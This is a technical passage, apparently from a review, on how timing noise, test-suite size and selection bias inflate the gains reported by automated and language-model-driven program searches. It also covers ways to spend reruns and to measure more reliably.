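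Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with its own target on fresh data. With a large pool and a short list, the top candidate's score was about as accurate as SIREN's estimate, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points respectively. Both methods correctly judged whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. A smaller *T* would bring SIREN closer to the choice most developers make, but its intervals might then need more cases to be reliable.

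Those intervals require that the cases be independent draws from the same source, that the pool be separate from the search, and that the weights change smoothly with the scores. Always picking the top scorer violates the last condition when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, 95 percent intervals covered the true value only 89.8 percent of the time under that rule, compared with 93.7 to 96.0 percent with softmax weights.

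The guarantee applies only to the current shortlist, and another run of the search might produce a better or worse one. If the developer uses SIREN's results to continue the search, they need a new pool for the next report.

### Reading a drop on held-out cases

A winner's score can drop on held-out cases because noise inflated its earlier score, because the search overfitted the program to the old cases, or because the new cases are harder or different. Scoring a fixed baseline on both sets helps separate these causes. The original program is a good baseline because it was finished before the search began. In the made-up example below, a developer tests it alongside the winner.

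| Test | Original program | Winner | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set, during the search | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Same cases, run again | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| New cases from the same source | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| New cases from a harder source | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The winner's score falls by 20 points in total. The original program loses 10 points on the harder cases, so about half of the winner's fall comes from their difficulty. The other half is overstatement, because the winner's gain over the original falls from 20 points to 10. Of those 10 lost points, 2 came from lucky reruns and 6 disappear on new cases from the same source. The last 2 seem to be lost because the improvement is less useful on the harder cases.

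The 6-point drop could be luck, if the program happened to suit the old cases, or overfitting, if the search shaped it to fit them. Reversing score differences at random, as described earlier, estimates how large a lucky gain selection alone would produce. If the drop is much larger than that, overfitting becomes the more likely explanation. The drop is also uncertain, because with 100 cases in each set, a fall from 78 to 72 percent has a standard error of about 6 points.

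A baseline corrects for the difficulty of new cases only if the two programs can score differently on them. In one of Gallego's tasks, the winning kernel was 1.26 times as fast as the original on the search settings but no faster on the held-out one. Both kernels ran at 97 percent of the hardware's limit on the held-out setting, so even a real improvement could hardly show.

Another kernel was 6.87 times as fast as the original when its input values were evenly spread, but only 1.02 times as fast when a few values were very common. It used a method suited to evenly spread data. The timings were precise to within a few percent at worst, so timing noise can't explain such a large drop in speedup.

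Of the 53 kernels that were at least 5 percent faster on the search settings, 16 failed to reach that threshold on the held-out setting. Gallego attributed three failures to overfitting of this kind and two to a lack of room for improvement. The other eleven kernels either treated the benchmark's settings differently from others or gave wrong answers on settings that the search never tested. Smaller losses were harder to classify. Gallego counted two kernels that ran 3 and 6 percent slower than the originals as overfitted, but a language model that graded them independently attributed the slowdowns to noise.

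Splitting the data can also cause a drop by leaving too little data for the method under test, as it did in Bae's study of routing programs. Splitting made little difference on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar problems, where giving some problems more tries than others helped much more. The recalculated gains for two programs were 14.1 and 12.7 percent on the full data, and 13.9 and 12.0 percent with splitting.

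## How much program scores vary: timing, hardware and small test suites

The timing examples so far assumed 3 percent noise. In real programs, timing noise ranges from a fraction of a percent to far more than 3 percent, depending on how long the program runs, what else the machine is doing and where the code sits in memory. The noise in test suite scores depends mainly on the number of tests.

### Short GPU kernels vary most

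KernelBrain, a system from Microsoft, uses a language model to search for faster GPU kernels. In *KernelBrain*, Che and Peng (2026) timed the system's kernels on an NVIDIA A100 for six common neural-network operations, at three sizes each. To measure how much iterations varied within a benchmark run, they divided the slower percentiles of iteration time by the median. A 99th-percentile ratio of 1.25 means that one iteration in a hundred takes at least 25 percent longer than the median.

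| Kernel | 90th percentile / median | 95th / median | 99th / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, small | 1.077 | 1.135 | 1.254 |
| Normalization, large | 1.041 | 1.051 | 1.070 |
| Matrix times vector, small | 1.074 | 1.090 | 1.112 |
| Matrix times vector, large | 1.016 | 1.022 | 1.029 |
| Attention, short sequence | 1.012 | 1.017 | 1.180 |
| Attention, long sequence | 1.010 | 1.012 | 1.015 |
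| Grouped convolution, small | 1.012 | 1.013 | 1.025 |
| Grouped convolution, large | 1.023 | 1.033 | 1.034 |
| Softmax, large | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.011 |

Timings for most kernels varied less at larger sizes, but the convolution's did not. Short-sequence attention has a heavy tail. Its 99th-percentile ratio is 1.18, while normally distributed noise with the same 90th percentile would give about 1.02. The tail is on the slow side because an interruption can delay a kernel by any amount, but the kernel can't run much faster than the hardware allows. These delays are more likely to make a search discard a good kernel than keep a bad one.

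KernelBrain's first round of screening uses four timed iterations per candidate. Suppose two small matrix-vector kernels differ in speed by 2 percent. If the noise is roughly normal, the 90th percentile implies a standard deviation of about 6 percent per iteration. The average of four iterations would then rank the faster kernel first only 69 percent of the time. For the large version of these kernels, it would be right 99 percent of the time. Both figures are optimistic because the percentiles don't include differences between runs.

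Nava Garcia and Reguly (2026), in *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications*, explain why timings of short kernels vary more. Launching a kernel, synchronizing it and reading the timer take time however little work the kernel does, so fluctuations in that overhead make up a larger share of a short measurement than of a long one.

Their own tuning software is also subject to the winner's curse. It times each allowed arrangement of a GPU's threads into blocks once and keeps the fastest. For a two-dimensional problem, up to 51 arrangements are allowed. If all 51 were equally fast, the winner would still appear about 2.3 noise standard deviations faster than average.

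The default arrangement is always one of the candidates, so if timings were exact, the tuned kernels should never be slower than the default. But in 72 of 995 combinations of application, input and GPU, the tuned application was slower, even though Nava Garcia and Reguly took the median of five runs. Some arrangements were likely chosen because of a single lucky timing, although noise in the final comparison may explain some of the slower results. Nava Garcia and Reguly plan to time the chosen arrangements repeatedly to identify those that won only because of noise.

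The gain from tuning also depended on the hardware. The median speedup was 1.02 on the A100 and 1.18 on AMD's MI300A. For one application, tuning more than doubled the speed on an NVIDIA H100 but increased it by only about 11 percent on an AMD MI250.

### A speedup includes the baseline's noise

Searches usually report a speedup, which is the baseline's time divided by the candidate's. Che and Peng, for example, divide one average time by the other. If the two timings have independent relative errors with standard deviations *v*_b and *v*_c, the relative error of the speedup is approximately

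√(*v*_b² + *v*_c²)

With 3 percent noise in each timing, the measured speedup has 4.2 percent noise. If the search times the baseline only once, the error in that timing makes every reported speedup too high or too low by the same factor, without changing the candidates' ranking. For example, if an interruption adds 18 percent to that timing, an exact copy of the baseline will appear to be 1.18 times as fast.

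*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme example of measurement noise from PIE, a project that trains models on pairs of slow and fast programs. PIE's developers found spurious speedups of 1.91 times between identical programs.

The timing method can also change the result. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, warn that work done by the CPU can account for most of the measured time of a small GPU kernel. Suppose this overhead is 20 microseconds and a search cuts the kernel's own time from 10 microseconds to 5. A timer that includes the overhead shows a speedup of 1.2 (from 30 microseconds to 25), while a timer on the GPU shows a speedup of 2.

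Two timing methods can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose one candidate runs a single 12-microsecond kernel and another runs two 5-microsecond kernels. The second uses less GPU time, at 10 microseconds. But if each launch adds 4 microseconds, the first takes 16 microseconds in total and the second takes 18. Lange and colleagues therefore built several ways of estimating run time into robust-kbench, their benchmark for generated kernels.

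### Busy machines and drifting services

Chambon and colleagues trained language models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems and scored each solution by its speed relative to a fixed set of human solutions. When they timed programs on the machines that were running the training, rerunning unchanged code moved its percentile rank by 41 points on average, enough to take a program from the middle of the human ranking to near the top.

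They also tried to convert these local timings into those an isolated service would give. Over 36,660 pairs, their fitted formulas were less accurate than simply predicting the average, so the local error was not a constant shift they could subtract. They moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each program. With the ranking method they chose, scores varied by about 3 points across repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart on average.

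Timings from the isolated service still shared an error, which drifted as the service's load or software changed. The correction between two of the service's states included a fixed shift of 53 milliseconds. The original contest tests took 88 milliseconds on average, so a shift that size could make a program look 60 percent slower than an equally fast one timed earlier. After Chambon and colleagues corrected for the drift, the rank correlation between stored and fresh results rose from 0.54 to 0.96. A search that compares new candidates with stored scores needs either this kind of correction or fresh timings of the incumbent.

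### Memory layout changes speed without changing the algorithm

Programs that run on ordinary processors have another source of error, and rerunning them doesn't reveal it. In "Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!" (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues tested whether a compiler's -O3 optimization setting produced faster programs than -O2. The answer depended on two details unrelated to the algorithm: the order in which the build process joins the compiled files (link order), and the total size of the environment variables, which are settings that the operating system copies into a program's memory when it starts.

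Both details move code or data to different memory addresses. A processor keeps recently used memory in a small, fast cache, and an item's address determines where in the cache it can go. Moving a function by a few bytes can make two heavily used pieces of code compete for the same place, or change how well the processor predicts which branch the program will take next. The program performs the same calculation but spends more or less time waiting.

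Mytkowicz and colleagues found this bias with both compilers and on all three processor designs they tried, one of which was simulated. They also surveyed 133 recent papers and found that none of those with experimental results had dealt with the problem adequately.

This is shared error because every run of the same compiled program in the same setup has much the same layout. Suppose a layout makes a program 4 percent faster and rerun noise is 1 percent. Averaging a hundred reruns removes nearly all the noise but leaves the 4 percent, and the close agreement between runs makes the result look precise. Many operating systems load a program at a different address each time it starts, but they move its code as a block, so the arrangement within the block stays the same.

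Comparing two programs in the same session mostly cancels the effect of a hot machine, but it doesn't reliably cancel layout error. An edit that adds one instruction moves the code after it, so each child has a slightly different layout from its parent. A search that tries 200 variants also tries up to 200 layouts, and it may keep a variant whose only advantage is its layout. That variant really is faster in the build the search tested, but the gain may vanish when someone links the code into a larger application.

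Curtsinger and Berger's "Stabilizer" (2013) describes a tool that repeatedly moves a program's code and data to random places while it runs. Errors caused by layout then vary randomly between runs, so they average out over repeated runs. They found that changing the link order alone could slow a program by as much as 57 percent. When they randomized the layout and tested a standard set of benchmark programs, they couldn't distinguish the overall benefit of -O3 over -O2 from noise.

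### How much a small test suite can tell

For a suite of pass-or-fail tests, a short formula gives the test-sample error. If a program passes a share *p* of all relevant cases and the suite has *n* cases drawn independently at random, the standard error of its measured pass rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Each result is 1 or 0 with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* of them divides the variance by *n*. The table gives the standard error for a program with a true pass rate of 80 percent. For a program that passes every test, the last column gives the highest true failure rate that would still leave it a 5 percent chance of doing so.

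| Tests | Standard error at 80% | Value of one test | Failure rate still plausible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 4 points | 11% |
| 100 | 4 points | 1 point | 3% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 0.2 points | 0.6% |

The last column is needed because the formula fails for a perfect score. A measured pass rate of 100 percent gives a standard error of zero, even if the suite has only one test.

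On 25 tests, a program with a true pass rate of 80 percent will score 92 percent or more about one time in ten. If a search tries 20 such programs and their errors are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will score that high.

Suppose two programs have true pass rates of 80 and 84 percent. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 2 percentage points would take about 740 tests per program if the two ran on different tests, or about 250 if they ran on the same tests and their results differed on 10 percent of them.

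Real test suites often contain less information than their size suggests. Suppose a suite has 100 tests in 20 groups of five, and each group checks one feature. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score is three times what it would be if the tests were independent, so the suite is as informative as about 33 independent tests.

The choice of inputs can have a large effect on measured speed. Nava Garcia and Reguly timed a combustion simulation on the MI300A with grids of different shapes but the same number of cells, and the slowest shape took 35 percent longer than the fastest. In robust-kbench, kernels optimized for one input shape lost performance on new shapes in two simple tasks but kept their gains in a more complex one, a block of an image-recognition network.

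### Repaired programs that passed weak tests

Before language models began writing code, research on automated program repair showed how serious this problem can be. A repair tool edits a faulty program until it passes all the tests. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, does this with genetic programming. In "Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?" (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg and a related tool on faulty programs written by students. They used one test suite to guide the repairs and an independent suite to check them.

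The repairs were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. The tools produced better repairs when the test suite exercised more of the code. Novice programmers also overfitted their fixes to the tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

In the same year, Qi, Long and colleagues examined published patches from GenProg and two other tools in "An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness". Most of the patches simply removed functionality. If a test checks only that a program doesn't crash, the program can pass once the faulty feature is deleted. The researchers then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier tools.

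Later studies found the same weakness in tests for code from language models. In "Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded the tests in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, by a factor of 80. The models' pass rates fell by as much as 29 percent. In "Are 'Solved Issues' in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?" (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu studied fixes for real software projects. About 8 percent of the fixes that the SWE-bench benchmark counted as correct failed other tests written by the projects' developers.

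Only some of these failures are due to chance. A weak test suite accepts many wrong programs, and a search that tries thousands of edits will often find one of them before a correct one.

### When noisy timings rank two programs correctly

Timing noise and the choice of tests act together when a search compares two correct programs. Chambon and colleagues simulated this case with a model in which the measured time on each test is

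measured time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + fixed-size error

The proportional error grows with the length of the test. The fixed-size error represents delays, such as scheduling, that don't depend on the test's length.

They simulated two kinds of test suite, one with 35 tests that typically took 0.1 seconds each and one with 122 tests that typically took 2.7 seconds each. One program was faster by an average of 20 percent of the typical time, but the difference varied from test to test, so the slower program could win some tests even without noise. They compared two scoring rules, a time limit that passes a program only if its slowest test finishes in time and a win count that picks the program that is faster on more tests.

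Proportional error gradually lowered the accuracy of both rules. Fixed-size error had a much greater effect on the short tests, where the time limit did little better than guessing, even when the researchers chose the best limit after seeing the results. But the win count remained clearly better than chance on those tests. On the longer tests, both rules still worked at much higher noise levels.

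Under a time limit, a delay on a single test can fail a program, and each extra test adds another chance of a delay. The limit also can't separate two programs that both pass or both fail. The win count compares the programs on every test, so a delay on one test changes only that test's result.

By a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, running more tests makes the faster program much more likely to win. Suppose that, however long a test runs, the error in its timing has a standard deviation of 53 milliseconds, the size of the drift in the timing service. The faster program would then win a single short test only about 61 percent of the time, but it would win the majority of 35 short tests about 90 percent of the time and the majority of 122 about 99 percent of the time. These figures assume the errors are independent. If a delay lasted for one program's whole session, it would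 affect all of that program's tests, and adding more tests would not help.

A 20 percent difference is also large for the later stages of a search. If the average difference were 2 percent and varied as much from test to test as before, counting wins on 122 tests would identify the faster program only about 77 percent of the time, even with perfect timing, because the result would still depend on which tests were chosen. Variants of one program may differ more consistently from test to test, which would make them easier to rank.

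### Noise compared with the gains that searches report

Many reported gains are far larger than ordinary timing noise. KernelBrain's grouped convolutions ran 5.7 to 6.7 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, compared with 3.6 to 5.4 times for a rival search system. The 99th percentile of these KernelBrain timings was at most 3.4 percent above the median. Novikov and colleagues reported an average speedup of 23 percent for AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication project, also well above noise of a few percent.

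Differences between competing search methods are often much smaller. In *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and their own, on four GPU kernels. Their method, which trains the model on programs it has found, came first on three kernels, leading the runner-up by 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2 percent. Each result is the average of the best speedups from four runs, and the table has no error bars.

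Leads of 0.2 and 0.3 percent would be weak evidence that one method is better if the timing noise were like that of KernelBrain's smaller kernels. Lu and colleagues summarize the results by average rank, which counts a 0.2 percent lead the same as a large one. But on one kernel, the speedups ranged from 1.09 for ShinkaEvolve to 4.55 for their own method, a gap too large to be ordinary timing noise.

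Accuracy gains call for similar caution. If a program's true pass rate is near 80 percent, its score on 100 independent tests has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 3-point gain is less than one standard error. With only 25 tests, each test is worth 4 points, so a 3-point gain is smaller than the effect of passing one more test.

A large total gain can also consist of steps that are each too small to measure reliably. A 30 percent speedup could come from 26 edits that each make the program 1 percent faster. With 3 percent noise in each timing, one comparison of the first and last programs would almost certainly show an improvement. But each edit would have only a 59 percent chance of beating a fresh timing of the current best program, compared with 50 percent for an edit that did nothing.

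## Repeated measurement: how to spend reruns, and what they cannot fix

Averaging several runs makes small improvements easier to detect. With 3 percent noise per timing, a program that is 1 percent faster wins only 59 percent of comparisons when the search times each program once, 76 percent when it averages nine timings of each, and 92 percent when it averages 36. But every rerun takes time that the search could have spent on another candidate.

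### The square-root law

The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of *m* readings with noise *e* has variance *m* × *e*². Dividing the sum by *m* to get the average divides the variance by *m*², which leaves *e*²/*m*. The noise in the average is therefore

*e* / √*m*

Four runs halve the noise, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred.

The errors are often not independent. Runs made one after another in the same session share some of the same conditions. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the noise in the average is

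*e* √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*)

If the correlation ρ between the errors of different runs is 0.2, averaging nine runs reduces 3 percent noise to 1.6 percent, compared with 1 percent if the errors were independent. No number of runs will bring it below 1.3 percent. Restarting the program between runs and spreading the runs over several sessions brings the errors closer to independence.

### More candidates or more reruns

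In the example of 200 variants, the search spent its 200 runs by timing each variant once. It could also have written fewer variants and timed each one several times. To compare these plans, replace *e*² in the earlier formula for the winner's true lead with *e*²/*m*:

true lead = κ *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²/*m*)

As before, *s* is 1 percent, *e* is 3 percent and κ is the expected maximum. With 22 candidates and nine runs each, κ is 1.91 and the noise in each average is 1 percent. The true lead is therefore 1.91/√2, or 1.35 percent.

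| Candidates | Runs each | Noise in the average | κ | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.0% | 2.75 | 8.7% | 0.87% |
| 50 | 4 | 1.5% | 2.25 | 4.1% | 1.25% |
| 22 | 9 | 1.0% | 1.91 | 2.7% | 1.35% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.67% | 1.54 | 1.9% | 1.28% |

Cutting the number of candidates from 200 to 22 lowers κ by less than a third, while running each one nine times cuts the noise by two thirds. With more than nine runs each, most of the remaining spread in the scores comes from real differences between candidates, so further reruns gain less than is lost by testing fewer candidates. The measured lead is a poor guide to the best plan because it is highest for the plan with the slowest winner.

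The best way to split 200 timings between candidates and reruns depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences. If the noise were 1 percent, timing 100 candidates twice would give a winner truly 2.05 percent faster than average, only slightly better than the 1.94 percent from timing 200 once. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette's finding that rough evaluations can make a search more efficient fits this case. If the noise is 3 percent but the true speeds differ by only 0.3 percent, as they might late in a search, it is best to time about eight candidates 25 times each. The winner is then truly 0.19 percent faster than average, compared with 0.08 percent when 200 candidates are timed once.

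These figures count only timing runs, but each new candidate also needs a call to a language model and usually a compilation. If producing a candidate uses as much of the budget as five runs, the same budget covers either 33 candidates timed once, with a true lead of 0.66 percent, or ten timed fifteen times each, with a true lead of 1.22 percent.

### Spending more on promising candidates

Splitting runs equally among candidates wastes runs on those that are clearly slow. The simplest remedy is to rerun a candidate only if its first timing beats the incumbent. In an earlier example, one proposal in ten made a 100-millisecond program 3 milliseconds faster, the other nine made it 2 milliseconds slower, and each timing had 3 milliseconds of noise. Suppose the incumbent's speed is known accurately and the search times each proposal once. If a proposal beats the incumbent, the search runs it four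 more times and accepts it only if the average of those four timings also beats the incumbent.

The first timing lets through 25 percent of the harmful proposals, and 9 percent of those pass the second test. For every ten proposals, the search uses 22.5 runs and accepts on average 0.82 helpful changes and 0.21 harmful ones, making the program about 2 milliseconds faster. Dividing the same runs equally, at 2.25 per proposal, would let through 1.4 harmful changes and leave the program's speed roughly unchanged.

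An evaluation cascade applies this idea to a whole batch. For example, a search could time 100 variants once, keep the ten fastest, and time each survivor ten more times, which again takes 200 runs. The survivors average 0.55 percent faster than the batch, and the one that performs best in the second stage is about 1.05 percent faster still. The winner's true lead is therefore about 1.6 percent, larger than with any plan in the table.

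Successive halving repeats the cut several times, with an equal share of the budget for each round. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied it to tuning machine-learning models in 2016. With 200 runs and 40 variants, it works as follows:

1. Time all 40 variants once and drop the slower half.
2. Time the remaining 20 twice and drop the slower half again.
3. Continue with four runs for each of the ten survivors, then eight for each of the next five.
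4. Time the last two variants 20 times each and keep the faster one.

| Round | Variants | Runs each | Noise in the average | Variants kept | Their average true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 3.0% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.1% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 1.5% | 5 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 1.1% | 2 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 0.67% | 1 | 1.6% |

The last column is an approximation that assumes the survivors' true speeds are normally distributed and that each round ranks them by their new timings alone. The truly fastest of the 40 variants is typically 2.2 percent faster than average, and successive halving has about a one in four chance of eliminating it in the first round. A related method, Hyperband, runs successive halving several times with different numbers of starting candidates, because the best number is hard to know beforehand.

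Racing runs every candidate in turn, calculates a confidence interval for each average, and drops a candidate once its whole interval lies below the leader's, rather than on a fixed schedule. Oded Maron and Andrew Moore used racing in 1994 to choose between machine-learning models. With 3 percent noise and intervals that extend two standard errors either side of the average, two candidates separate after *m* runs each if the measured gap exceeds 12/√*m* percent. A program that is 20 percent slower than the leader usually drops out after one run and one that is 4 percent slower after about nine, but a 1 percent gap takes about 144 runs. A race therefore needs a limit on its total runs, or near-ties will use up the budget. Because the search checks the intervals after every run, they must be wider than ordinary ones or come from a method built for repeated checks, like the betting test.

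Optimal computing budget allocation, developed by Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues around 2000, calculates how many runs each candidate should get. It tries to maximize the chance of picking the truly best candidate. For a rival *i* with noise σᵢ that trails the leader by δᵢ, the number of runs is proportional to

*N*ᵢ ∝ (σᵢ / δᵢ)²

and the leader gets

*N*_leader = σ_leader √(Σᵢ *N*ᵢ² / σᵢ²)

Suppose three rivals trail the leader by 1, 2 and 4 percent, and all four programs are equally noisy. Of 100 runs, the leader gets about 44 and the rivals about 43, 11 and 3. The rule depends on the true gaps, which are unknown, so in practice the search runs every candidate a few times, estimates the gaps, allocates a few more runs and estimates the gaps again. If the early leader was lucky, the other programs' gaps look too large, but the leader also gets many of the next runs, which tend to bring its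 average back down.

### A cascade with three levels

All these methods start with a batch of finished candidates, but in an evolutionary search new candidates keep arriving. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a cascade that lets new candidates compete against an established leader. The system evolves reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a program, called an agent, to act by trial and error. To test a candidate, it trains an agent with that algorithm and measures how well the agent does. The result depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, so a rerun trains an agent again with a different seed.

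The cascade's three levels differ in training length and number of seeds. The table shows averages per search on six tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move.

| Level | Training steps | Seeds | Candidates tested | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| L1 | 200,000 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| L2 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 29 |

The system scores each new batch of candidates at L0. The best of the batch moves up to L1, along with any other candidate that beats the current L1 leader's L0 score. At most 30 candidates can move up during a search. At the end, the five best programs at L1 go on to L2, and the best of those wins. The whole search takes about 87 GPU-hours, while testing all 230 candidates at L2 would take about 1,330.

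The threshold for moving up to L1 is a stored score from a single seed, so a leader that was lucky at L0 makes promotion harder for every other candidate. Promoting the best of each batch regardless of the threshold limits this harm.

L0 can also reject algorithms that learn slowly at first but end up ahead. They will score badly after 50,000 steps with any seed, so more seeds at L0 wouldn't save them. Across 466 candidates, the rank correlation with L2 scores was 0.80 for L1 scores and 0.73 for L0 scores. But Li and colleagues caution that much of the L0 figure comes from differences between tasks, which don't help a search rank the candidates for one task.

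It is unclear how much the cascade improved the winners. On four tasks with one family of algorithms, the full system's winners averaged 0.784 (higher is better), compared with 0.728 for searches that used only L0, 0.691 for only L1 and 0.700 for only L2. The L2 search could evaluate only 13 candidates. But the single-level searches also lacked two other features of the full system, so the cascade may not explain the gap. With a second family of algorithms, the L2 search beat the full system on both tasks. Li and colleagues claim an advantage for the cascade only in the first family.

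Three seeds can also be too few. On one robot task, the winning program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so its average of 965 is far from all three scores. On another task, a run either succeeds with a score of about −130 or fails with −200. The winner succeeded with eight of ten seeds and averaged −144.9, but in an earlier test with three seeds it failed twice and averaged −178.6. If the true success rate is 80 percent, a three-seed test will have at least two failures about one time in ten.

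### How to time a program

Good timing practice reduces the error in each reading, so the search needs fewer reruns. The first runs of a program are often slow because the system is still loading code, filling caches and raising the processor's clock speed. Timing protocols therefore discard some warm-up runs. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet et al., 2026) describes a search for fast GPU kernels that warms up for at least one second and at least ten runs.

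Their system first makes a few trial runs to estimate how long the kernel takes, then sets the number of timed runs so that the main measurement also lasts at least a second. A fixed number of runs would be too few for a very fast kernel and more than necessary for a slow one.

The fixed overhead of each measurement matters most for fast kernels. Wiedemann and colleagues spread this overhead over many runs by repeating the kernel for at least a hundredth of a second before each synchronization, when the timer waits for the GPU to finish. If the kernel takes 5 microseconds and synchronization takes 10, each synchronization covers about 2,000 runs and adds 0.005 microseconds to each.

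A GPU's clock speed can change with temperature and load. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several evolutionary systems on 16 GPU kernels and set the GPU to its maximum frequency to reduce this variation. The GPU may still slow down at that setting if it overheats, so a lower fixed speed can give steadier timings.

Yan and colleagues also changed a standard benchmark script to flush the GPU's L2 cache. When a kernel runs repeatedly on the same data, that data may already be in the cache, so the kernel finishes faster than it would in real use. Flushing the cache before every run prevents this, but it conflicts with running a kernel thousands of times without a pause. The better choice depends on whether the data will be in the cache in real use.

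Locking the clock matters less if the search alternates between timing the candidate and the incumbent. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested KernelSeek, an agent that speeds up existing kernels. They left the clocks unlocked, timed the competing kernels back to back on one idle GPU, and reported only ratios. Four separate batches of timings agreed to within 0.3 percent on every overall result, although the ratios for individual tests varied by up to 6 percent.

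The order of the runs also matters. If a machine gets 1 percent slower with each run as it heats up, timing the incumbent twice and then the candidate twice makes the candidate look 2 percent slower than it is. Running them in the order incumbent, candidate, candidate, incumbent makes the slowdown affect both averages equally.

The last decision is how to combine the readings. If nine runs take 100 milliseconds and an interruption stretches the tenth to 150, the mean is 105 and the median is 100. The median is usually safer because an occasional interruption barely changes it. But when the noise is normally distributed, the median needs about 57 percent more runs than the mean to be as precise. It can also hide a real slowdown, such as a pause to clear memory on every tenth run. The mean includes those pauses, so it is the better choice when the total time across all runs matters.

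If interruptions only add time, the minimum of repeated timings is the closest estimate of how long the program takes when undisturbed. But the minimum tends to fall as runs are added, so every program must be run the same number of times. It also favors programs whose timings vary more. If two programs both average 100 milliseconds, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 millisecond for one and 3 for the other, their fastest times in ten runs will average about 98.5 and 95.4 milliseconds.

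### Fresh readings for the winner

A program's reported score should exclude the reading that led the search to select it. If the search times the winner of the 200 variants nine more times and averages all ten readings, the winner's measured lead will be about 1.65 percent, nearly twice its true lead of 0.87 percent. Averaging only the nine new readings avoids this bias, because the search took them after choosing the program.

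The same applies when the search selects on averages. In the plan with 22 candidates, the search used all nine of the winner's readings to select it, and their average overstates its lead by 1.35 points. The bias is smaller after a cascade. In the last round of the successive halving example, the winner's average is only about 0.3 points too high, because only two candidates remained and each had 20 runs. Adding readings from the earlier rounds would reintroduce some of the luck that helped the winner survive them.

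Li and colleagues followed this rule when testing two of the three families of algorithms. They called the winners' selection scores biased upward and reported scores from new evaluations instead. The new score was lower on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.071 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher on the other two.

Extra readings do harm if a program can win on any single one of them. Oliaro and colleagues found this in an automated agent they had built before KernelSeek. The agent replaced its best kernel whenever a new measurement was more than 3 percent better. The last kernel it accepted as an improvement was byte-for-byte identical to an earlier one, and the agent accepted it because one of 54 measurements of the same code happened to clear the threshold. If an unchanged program has only a 2 percent chance of passing such a threshold on each try, it still has a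 66 percent chance of passing at least once in 54 tries. Averaging the 54 readings would have cut the noise to about a seventh of that in a single reading.

A convincing final measurement can take many runs. With 3 percent noise, taking 36 new timings each of the winner and the original program gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points on the difference between them. A true gain of 1.35 percent would be just under two standard errors.

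### Errors that return on every rerun

Reruns reduce only the errors that change from one run to the next. A lucky memory layout, for example, helps a variant every time. If *u* is the size of the errors that differ between candidates but stay the same on a rerun, the winner's true lead becomes

κ *s*² / √(*s*² + *u*² + *e*²/*m*)

When *u* is 2 percent, the plan with 22 candidates and nine runs each gives 0.78 percent instead of 1.35 percent. Fifty candidates with four runs each now do slightly better, at 0.84 percent, because reruns remove a smaller part of the total error. If the incumbent was timed in a different session, reruns within one session also can't remove that session's shared error from the comparison.

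Test-sample error also stays the same on a rerun. Suppose a program's answers vary from run to run, as they do when it calls a language model, and the budget allows *B* evaluations. The search can use *N* different cases and run each of them *B*/*N* times. Let *v*_c be the variance in the pass rate between cases and *v*_r the average variance between runs of the same case. The variance of the program's score is

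*v*_c / *N* + *v*_r / *B*

The second term depends only on the total number of evaluations. The first shrinks as the number of cases grows, so new cases are always better than reruns if both take the same resources. For a program that passes 80 percent of the time on average, with *v*_c at 0.09 and *v*_r at 0.07, running 40 cases three times gives a standard error of 5.3 points, and running 120 cases once gives 3.7. Even endless reruns of the 40 cases would leave a standard error of 4.7 points.

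A fixed list of seeds has a similar effect. Li and colleagues specify the same three seeds for full-length training on most tasks. If the original selection also used those seeds, a program that happened to do well on them may have kept some of its advantage on re-evaluation.

Reruns can't correct a flaw in the evaluator either. In the task where a failed run scores −200, the original program failed with all ten seeds, so it got the same score each time and there was no rerun noise. But the formula that converts results to a common scale turned −200, the worst possible score, into 0.908 out of 1.

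A faulty correctness test can likewise give the same wrong answer every time. Wiedemann and colleagues noticed that a popular kernel benchmark allows errors large enough for wrong kernels to pass when the correct outputs are small numbers. When they applied a stricter test to 229 kernels published by an earlier project, 53 failed.

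## Controlled experiments that compare selection scores with unseen data

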